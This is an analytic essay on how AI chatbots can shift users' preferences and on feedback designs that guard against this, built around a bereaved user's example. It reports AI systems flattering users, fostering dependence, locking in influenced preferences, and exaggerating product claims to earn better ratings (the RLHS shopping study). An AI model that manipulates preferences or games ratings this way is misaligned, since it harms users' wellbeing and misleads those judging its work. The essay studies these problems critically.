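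Using her initial preferences seems safer, but the result depends on when the forum first asks about them. If she has already spent a month with another chatbot by then, the AI plan wins by 27 to 15, and the forum will treat the preferences that chatbot influenced as her starting point. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment "lock-in". In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a troubled user approves of at the start, and may go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

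In their view, ordinary preference training resembles the aim of satisfying final preferences, because people judge an output after reading it. Anything in the output that wins them over, including flattery, counts in its favour. The resemblance is weak when the raters are paid contractors, who read a few replies written for other people and have not spent a month with the model. It is stronger when a company trains on ratings from its regular users.

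Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims and find a fault in each. Under the most cautious, a plan is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as having no AI system under every set of preferences the person could come to have. If the volunteer would have answered anyway, the AI plan fails, because it scores 12 under Maryam's first preferences and the volunteer scores 21. If nobody would have answered, and a month without answers scores zero under both her first and later preferences, both plans pass. The rule then gives no way to choose between them, because the volunteer scores higher under her first preferences, by 21 to 12, and the AI scores higher under her later ones, by 27 to 15.

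The totals also assume that a 9 from the changed Maryam means as much as a 9 from the original one. If the month with the AI has only made her give higher scores, the AI plan gains points without making her any better off. The same numbers could also describe a month in a choir that she joined reluctantly and came to love, and most people would be glad that somebody had talked her into that. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example and conclude that the mathematics alone may not show which preferences should count.

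### Why neither the earlier nor the later self can simply decide

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because it can't have them, and Elster calls such preferences adaptive. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, the fox would lose nothing by going without. Elster asks why people's wants should decide what they get when those wants already depend on what is available. If a forum replaced its night volunteers with a chatbot and found a year later that nobody asked for volunteers any more, that would be poor evidence that nobody had lost anything.

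Elster's argument counts against relying on the later self's preferences, but Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises a problem for relying on the earlier self's. Parfit considers a youthful ambition to be a poet, held whether or not he would still want it later. It is hard to believe that such an ambition obliges a middle-aged man who has lost all interest in poetry to start writing it. In Carroll and colleagues' adaptation, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant can push him into becoming one, but once he does, he hates it. An assistant that served only his original preferences would keep him writing poetry indefinitely.

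Parfit distinguishes desires that depend on their own persistence from desires that don't, and Maryam can say which kind she has. She may want human company only for as long as she enjoys it, as she might want a particular brand of tea. Then nothing is lost if the wish fades. But she may think that having people in her life matters even if she someday stops feeling like seeing them. In that case she would have wanted to prevent the wish from fading, and it deserves some weight after it has gone.

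The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can see far enough ahead to make such choices well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience, in her sense, teaches people something they could not have learned without having it and changes their core preferences. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have done it, and they say it is the best thing ever. Their enthusiasm is sincere, but they are judging as vampires. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that people might be happy with whichever option they chose in a life-changing decision, so their later approval can't show which option was better.

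Devoted users of a companion chatbot are in some ways like the vampires, but becoming a vampire is irreversible, while Maryam can try a chatbot for a week and stop. She can also ask friends who have tried it and given it up, whereas Paul's chooser has no former vampires to ask.

Pettigrew would let the different selves share the decision. He treats a person as something like a group made up of past, present and future selves, and chooses by a weighted average of what each option is worth to them. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* gives his reasons: the decision affects future selves, and past selves may have made sacrifices that put the present one where it is. To apply this to Maryam's monthly values, give her future self a weight of w and her present self the rest. If she chooses the AI, the future self is the changed one, so the two options are worth

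AI: 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

Volunteer: 7(1 − w) + 7w = 7

The AI comes out ahead only if w is above 0.6. This is more sensible than letting one self decide, but the result depends on the weight, and Pettigrew leaves open whether some selves deserve more than others. It would be odd to give full weight to a self that someone created to get the result they wanted.

Asking Maryam which set of preferences she would rather have doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Pettigrew points out, this higher-level preference often changes along with the ordinary one. It may also have a bad origin. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, recalls Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did. Her reluctance may well be more independent than that wish. Endorsement on reflection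 is better evidence than a rating given on the night, but influence can corrupt it too.

### Telling learning from manipulation

If neither the earlier nor the later self has automatic authority, whose preferences count must depend partly on how the change came about. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues call for a new field of research on how AI systems change preferences, and separate permissible changes from manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a similar distinction to people whose moral judgements shift over time. A later answer has a good claim to count if the person has deliberated more fully, but a weaker one if they have stopped considering all the information. Four questions help to tell such cases apart.

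It matters whether the change came through reasons or accurate experience. Maryam may have found that the AI's suggestions helped her sleep, or that it never made her feel like a burden. These facts about the AI are relevant to whether she should use it. It is different if she came to trust the AI because it agreed with her about her cousin. She did experience that agreement, but it wasn't evidence of whether she was right.

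Colburn thinks people fail to decide for themselves when the cause of a preference has to stay hidden from them to work. The fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour once it realises it believes this only because it can't reach them. Colburn also describes a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film so that the audience wants some in the interval. People who learn of the trick may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. On this account, deliberate adjustment is innocent. If Maryam knows that volunteers are scarce and decides to get used to an AI on weeknights, the change doesn't depend on her ignorance.

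Colburn presents the absence of such hidden influence as necessary for independence but does not claim that it is sufficient. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) holds that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. Many gamblers, for example, could explain how a slot machine keeps them playing. So while a preference is suspect if people drop it after learning what influenced it, it may still be unsound if they keep it.

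To judge whether the influence was an aim of the system, a company can ask whether the system's plan would still score best if the user's preferences stayed the same. This test applies even if the AI doesn't intend anything. In the example above, the plan fails the test, because without the change the AI plan scores 12 and the volunteer 21. The plan wins only by changing the preferences of the person who judges it, which is a serious warning sign. An AI that wins people over but would have scored well anyway is less worrying.

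People also have preferences about what may change them. Maryam might happily let an AI help her overcome her fear of strangers, but she has never agreed to let it make her fonder of AI. *Solutions to preference manipulation* treats such permission as a main difference between self-development and manipulation.

Pettigrew contrasts lasting changes in preference, such as those that come with parenthood, with temptation. In his example, he wants to spend five minutes on social media, wants thirty once he has logged on, and thinks after logging off that five would have been best. The preference for thirty minutes lasts only while he is online. Two weeks without the chatbot would show whether Maryam's preference is also temporary. But if her friends have stopped calling, or the forum has let its volunteers go, she may have nobody to go back to even if she changes her mind.

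No company could put these questions to each of its users. *Constructive Alignment* suggests limiting how much the system influences them instead. It compares the preferences people would develop with the system to those they would develop under a baseline, then caps both the total difference and the largest single step. Where researchers can't observe preferences directly, they could compare people's choices in a fixed situation, such as whether to talk to an AI or a human. Those choices shifted measurably in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, so the calculation is feasible. A cap restricts a useful lesson as much as a manipulative one, and somebody still has to choose the baseline. But slower change gives people time to notice that their preferences are shifting.

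### The poetry course

A defender of the chatbot can reply that education does all of this, so if the chatbot's influence is suspect, a poetry course's should be too. A student may start the course finding T. S. Eliot dull and finish it loving him. The teacher set out to change the student's taste, and much of the change came from mere exposure. The student could not have judged the new preference beforehand, will approve of it afterwards, and can't unlearn it.

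Much of this is right. A taste isn't discredited just because it came from exposure, is permanent, or was produced deliberately. A reader who learns that she likes a style partly because it has become familiar can go on enjoying it, since she has made no mistake. Some literary education also deserves the suspicion. A student who likes Eliot only because she has picked up that clever people admire him might stop liking him once she realizes this.

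The remaining difference is in how a good course works. The teacher points to things in the poem, such as a change of rhythm or an echo of an earlier line, and the student can check that they are there and still decide that they don't matter. Students can also be told afterwards how the course changed their taste and remain comfortable with the result, whereas it is uncomfortable to think "I like this adviser because it never disagrees with me." Students usually know that the course is meant to change how they read, they meet other poets and critics along the way, and the teacher's success doesn't ordinarily depend on making them need more lessons.

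These are differences between good and bad influence, and they don't always favour humans over AI. A teacher can bully a class into the right opinions, while an AI could show a reader how a difficult poem works, disagree with them about it and recommend critics who think it overrated. Even a good course doesn't guarantee that the student's new taste is better than the old one. It gives the later preference a fair claim to count, but not to overrule the preferences of everyone who never took the course.

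### A pleasant surprise and a craving

The two kinds of user that appeared in the month-long trials do quite differently on these questions.

| Question | She learns that AI support is better than she expected | She wants it more while liking it less |
|---|---|---|
| Did reasons or accurate experience cause the change? | Largely yes, if the replies were honest | Doubtful, because her experience is getting worse |
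| Would it survive knowledge of the cause? | Probably | The urge might, but her approval of it might not |
| Was the influence an aim of the system? | Not necessarily, since good replies would be enough | Possibly, if the company rewards return visits |
| Can she go back? | Yes, if other people are still available | Perhaps only with difficulty |

Maryam's first score of 4 for a month with the AI was partly a forecast, and the forecast was wrong, so her pleasant surprise hardly counts as a conflict between her earlier and later selves. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in θ, so their model treats correcting a mistake and acquiring a new value as the same kind of change, even though correcting a mistake is a good reason to accept the later score. Other parts of her new outlook may deserve less trust. Her score for the volunteer fell from 7 to 5 during a month in which she learned nothing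 about volunteers. A company could reasonably keep the 9 for the AI and restore the 7 for the volunteer. The AI would then lead by two points instead of four, and it would lose that lead if much of the 9 came from flattery.

A company may misjudge the strength of the second user's preference if it relies on her behaviour. If she opens the chat every night, the company may infer that a month of these chats is worth 9 to her. If she would actually rate the month at 3, the volunteer is better by either of her two scores for the volunteer, and her nightly visits are a reason for concern.

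Wanting something more while enjoying it less is not always a bad sign. People keep doing physiotherapy exercises for months, more determined even as they enjoy them less, because the exercises work. Some of the 23% who showed this pattern in the trial by Kirk and colleagues may have had similar reasons. The way to find out is to ask Maryam why she keeps coming back, and to ask again after two weeks away. If she says the chats help her fall asleep, and her sleep has improved, her preference should count even though she no longer enjoys them. If she can give no reason and is relieved to have had the break, the preferences she had before the habit and during the break should count for more.

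## Ways of collecting feedback that guard against these errors

A company that asked Maryam why she opens the chat every night, and asked again after a two-week break, would learn things it couldn't learn by counting her visits. Companies usually collect feedback by having a stranger quickly compare two replies. Each change to that method described below corrects a particular error, but most introduce a new one.

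| Change | What the company collects | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the recipient | Ratings from the person who got the reply | A stranger may not know what that person needs |
| Name the author | Ratings by people who have the AI author in mind | Some replies work only if the reader imagines a human author |
| Ask later | A rating after some weeks, or once the outcome is known | Advice can please people before they act on it and fail them afterwards |
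| Measure wellbeing or behaviour | Sleep, mood, contact with friends | People can enjoy things that do them no good |
| Use trained judges | Ratings from counsellors, editors or other specialists | Lay raters miss some faults |
| Separate the raters | Ratings sorted by group, or each user's choice of style | One average hides people who want different things |
| Write a standard | Judgements of whether a reply follows stated principles | Raters sometimes reward flattery and false claims |

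### Asking the recipient

People who receive a reply know better than any hired rater whether it addressed what mattered to them, and a thumbs-up button collects their opinions almost for free. But there is little evidence that using their ratings would change which replies are preferred, since recipients in experiments have mostly agreed with strangers that AI replies are more caring than human ones.

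A known weakness of asking people to rate answers in their own conversations, as Chatbot Arena does, is that they seem to reward flattery. After a conversation about her quarrel with her cousin, Maryam is the best judge of whether she felt heard but a poor judge of whether she treated her cousin fairly, and a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down mixes the two judgments. A company could ask her only whether she felt heard, and ask someone with no stake in the quarrel whether she was fair. It would still hear only from users who choose to answer, who may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

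### Naming the author

Contractors presumably know they are comparing AI outputs, but they may not think about how this affects the person who receives one. The instructions could say that Maryam knows an AI wrote both replies, and ask which would help her more. That should keep contractors from giving "I know how empty the evenings feel" credit for sounding like a fellow mourner.

Telling raters that both replies are AI-written takes one line of text, though it may need repeating because people easily forget such labels. It also largely keeps prejudice against AI from affecting the comparison, since a penalty applied equally to both replies cancels out.

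Nobody seems to have published a test of a model trained this way. Raters might overcorrect and mark down any warmth from an AI, even warmth that users welcome. The company would still have to ask Maryam separately whether she would rather hear from a person.

### Asking once the outcome is known

When people buy something on a chatbot's advice, they soon find out whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a shopping chatbot that could see each product's features when the shopper could not. In one, the chatbot received feedback straight after the conversation. In the other, it received feedback only after another AI model had simulated what happened next, such as the shopper discovering that a new television lacked the required resolution. AI models played the shoppers and gave the feedback during training, and 200 people then tried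 the finished chatbots.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once they knew the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with a lower score for paying more than necessary. So people advised by the first chatbot would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet their first ratings were as high as the other group's, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have seen no problem.

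A simulated outcome helps even though the simulation can be wrong. Liang and colleagues explain that a rater who has to guess the outcome relies on the chatbot's own description, so the chatbot can get a better rating by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on what the shopper bought and not on how the chatbot described it. Errors in the simulation make the ratings less accurate, but they don't reward the chatbot for exaggerating the quality of a bad product.

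This argument works for much practical advice, but it is weaker for a condolence, because the words act directly on Maryam's feelings and there is no separate purchase to check. A simulator would have to guess how each message made her feel, as the contractor already did. The experiment was also an easy case because the models were small, the shoppers spent no money of their own, and every product either had the required feature or didn't. Training on shopping carried over to general tests of made-up facts, where the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, but the failure rate on a test of sycophancy fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%.

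The real version would be to show Maryam the message again after a month and ask what she thinks of it now. The two-week break matters because her answer might reflect habits the chatbot has given her in the meantime.

### Scarce and noisy evidence

Instead of asking people what they think, a company can measure how they sleep, how they feel and how often they see friends. It then no longer depends on whether people can tell what is good for them. The difficulty is that one style of reply rarely makes much difference to a life. With the usual statistical threshold, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations needs about

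15.7/d² people in each group.

A trial would need about 50 people in each group to detect a gap of 0.55 standard deviations, the difference in rated empathy between AI and human replies. It would need about 390 per group to detect the gap of 0.20 in social satisfaction between users of an agreeable and a neutral AI. To detect an effect of 0.05, the most that warmth could plausibly have had on emotional health in the month-long British trial, it would need about 6,300 per group. Even that trial would compare only two versions of a model, while training a reward model takes thousands of comparisons between individual replies.

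Behaviour is easier to record but harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates a commitment not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It is hard to tell which time is "non-beneficial", because the company's records show that Maryam spent forty minutes in the chat but not whether she benefited from it.

Critics can fairly object that delayed answers are too scarce and too noisy to train on. The noise is the lesser problem. Suppose 70% of people would be better off with the plainer of two replies, but by the time they answer, unrelated events have reversed 30% of their answers at random. The share who favour the plainer reply is then

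0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If a delayed measure is noisy, the plainer reply still wins, but it takes about 300 answers to show this reliably instead of about 50. Collecting more answers doesn't correct bias, though. If strangers choose the worse reply 60% of the time because it sounds kinder, a million of them will still favor the worse reply. Missing answers can bias a delayed measure too. The 28-day ChatGPT study had no usable answers from more than half of the people who enrolled, and people who get little from a chatbot may be the first to stop answering questions about it.

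A company can't follow up on every message, but before it releases a new version it can go back to a few thousand people and ask whether the reply helped. It can also ask those people several quick questions as soon as they get the reply, such as whether it told them anything they didn't want to hear, and find out which ones predict their later answers. It could then ask everyone those questions. The company would have to repeat this with each new model, because a model trained to do well on a quick question may do so without helping anyone later.

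### Trained judges and their AI stand-ins

Before their trial of empathy coaching, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues tested how closely different judges agree (*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, 2025). Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three AI models judged 200 text conversations in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. The judges answered 21 questions in all, such as how far the supporter validated the person's feelings. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is related to the kappa used for the fiction readers but counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

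Two experts typically scored 0.58 against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from early 2025, scored 0.60 against the experts' middle rating, and the crowdworkers scored 0.33. These results suggest that a company could get something close to expert judgement at AI prices. They don't show that the AI beat the experts, because a middle rating is easier to match than one person's.

The crowdworkers also gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts thought it dismissed the person's feelings, while one crowdworker thought it validated them. An hour of training did not bring crowdworkers up to the experts' level, and neither did averaging the marks of several crowdworkers.

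For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowdworkers' agreement with those ratings was 0.33, and the experts' was only 0.11. If the aim is to make people feel heard, this seems to favour the untrained crowdworkers as judges.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that it may not, since recipients and crowdworkers might both simply be generous. The formula for weighted kappa shows how much this could matter. If two judges' marks have the same spread s, correlate at r and differ by g points on average, then

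κ = r/(1 + g²/(2s²))

Suppose s is 1 and the crowdworkers' and experts' ratings both correlate with the recipients' at 0.33. Crowdworkers who are as generous as the recipients then score 0.33, and experts who mark two points lower score 0.33/3 = 0.11. These invented values reproduce the two reported figures exactly, although both groups would be equally good at telling which replies the recipients liked. Preference training uses only the order in which raters rank replies, so strictness by itself would do no harm. A better test would be to give recipients, experts and crowdworkers the same pairs of replies and check whose choices match the recipients'.

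Experts also agreed closely on whether a supporter asked questions or gave practical advice, which anyone can point to in the text, but less on whether the supporter showed understanding. The AI's agreement with the experts was lowest, at 0.17, on whether a reply dismissed someone's feelings, a fault that a company would very much want to catch. It seems sensible to use trained judges, human or AI, for specific questions on which experts agree, and not for a general verdict on which reply is better. This would also ease the worry about how much authority experienced judges should have over taste.

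### Separate groups and chosen styles

Training amplifies whatever the majority prefers, so pooling the choices of people who disagree can produce a model that suits only the larger group. A company could instead train a reward model for each group, but it would need more raters and would have to know in advance which groups matter. Letting users choose the model's style avoids both problems. By January 2026, ChatGPT users could select a base style and tone and adjust qualities such as warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

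Some users will choose flattery, as many did when they tried unlabelled AIs. OpenAI deals with this in its Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, by giving every instruction a level of authority that determines how easily a user can change it. Tone and style are at the lowest level, so the model can adapt them to hints in the conversation. Truthfulness is one level up, so the model departs from it only when a user explicitly asks, such as by requesting a one-sided essay. No user can change the rules at the top level, which include one against encouraging people to withdraw from their friends.

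This is a good way to respect taste without treating everything as taste, but it assumes that style and substance are separable. Models trained to sound warm make more errors, which suggests that the two may not be separable, so a company that offers a warmth setting should test accuracy at every level. Otherwise, users who choose a kinder tone may unknowingly get less accurate answers.

### Written standards

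Anthropic and OpenAI both publish standards that address reliance and flattery. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should avoid sycophancy. Relying on Claude is fine if the user would "endorse on reflection" doing so, as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion.

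OpenAI's Model Spec gives sample replies to a user who mentions feeling lonely tonight. An acceptable reply expresses sympathy and asks what would help. An unacceptable one says that the model wishes it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it happy. These examples come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has updated the document since, most recently in August 2026, when it clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises.

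The companies differ more in method than in aim. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Askell and colleagues worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Kumar and colleagues offer some support for this preference in their study of empathy coaching, where they observe that the same phrasing can validate someone in one context and patronise them in another. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules have an advantage, because outsiders can tell when a model breaks one.

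*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the document. For each conversation, a researcher checked a note on what would count as following the rule, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the model's reply from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 as a pass. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking may have scored highest partly because it graded its own replies. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are simple and the scores are not weighted by each rule's importance or how often it comes up. Older models were also trained under earlier versions of the rules.

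Anthropic says it will be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in the reports it publishes with each model. This is also a check on conduct, and a model can pass every test of this kind, for example by never telling Maryam that it misses her, without anyone finding out whether she is better off.

Writing down a standard also doesn't ensure that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI later explained that it was using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach its models how to apply the Model Spec, so the ratings could undermine the rule against sycophancy.

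Another objection, which is partly true, is that rules and experts let a few people decide what everyone else gets. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and members of the public can comment, but the company has the final say. The constitution lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors. But ordinary ratings can also come from a few people. InstructGPT's did, and users had no practical way to see what its contractors had collectively taught the model. People can at least read a published rule and object to it.

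The objection is strongest where no rule is needed. If a reader wants a rhyming poem, no committee should stop the model from writing one, and OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as it can at the lowest level of authority to avoid paternalism. The objection is much weaker against a rule that stops the AI from claiming grief it has never felt, because that rule protects users from being misled without restricting their tastes.

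### Two replies under four designs

Suppose Maryam writes that the evenings are the worst, and the model produces two replies:

- **Comforting:** "I know how empty the evenings feel. You did everything you could for him, and I'm always here."
- **Plainer:** "The evenings sound like the hardest part. What did you use to do then? Is there anyone you could ring tonight?"

The table gives invented results for 100 judges under each design. The last column shows how strongly a model trained with β = 0.1 would favour the winner if it started out equally likely to write either.

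| Design | Choose comforting | Choose plainer | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, blind | 60 | 40 | Comforting, by 58 to 1 |
| Bereaved users that night, aware that an AI is replying | 52 | 48 | Comforting, by 2 to 1 |
| The same users a month later | 42 | 58 | Plainer, by 25 to 1 |
| Counsellors applying a written standard | 30 | 70 | Plainer, by about 4,800 to 1 |

The strangers like the warmth. The bereaved users like it too, but some of them discount the first sentence because they know no AI has sat through such an evening. A month later, a few remember the plainer reply because it led them to ring somebody. The counsellors object that the comforting reply claims a feeling the AI may not have and reassures Maryam about events it knows nothing about.

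There is evidence that people value expressions of shared feeling less when they come from an AI, and that communication experts favour questions. The third row, however, is a guess. Someone who couldn't face a question that night might later be grateful for the comfort, and then the third row would contradict the fourth. The company would have to decide whether the counsellors had seen something the users missed or were applying a rule that didn't suit the situation.

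Averaging the four rows would be a poor solution because it gives the plainer reply 54% of the choices but hides the judges' reasons, which are more useful than the totals. The counsellors object to two statements in the comforting reply, not to comfort. A third reply could drop both statements and keep the warmth: "The evenings sound so empty now. Anyone would dread them. I can stay and talk, or help you think of someone to ring." This reply might well do better than either original under all four designs, but the company would only think of it by asking the judges to explain their choices.
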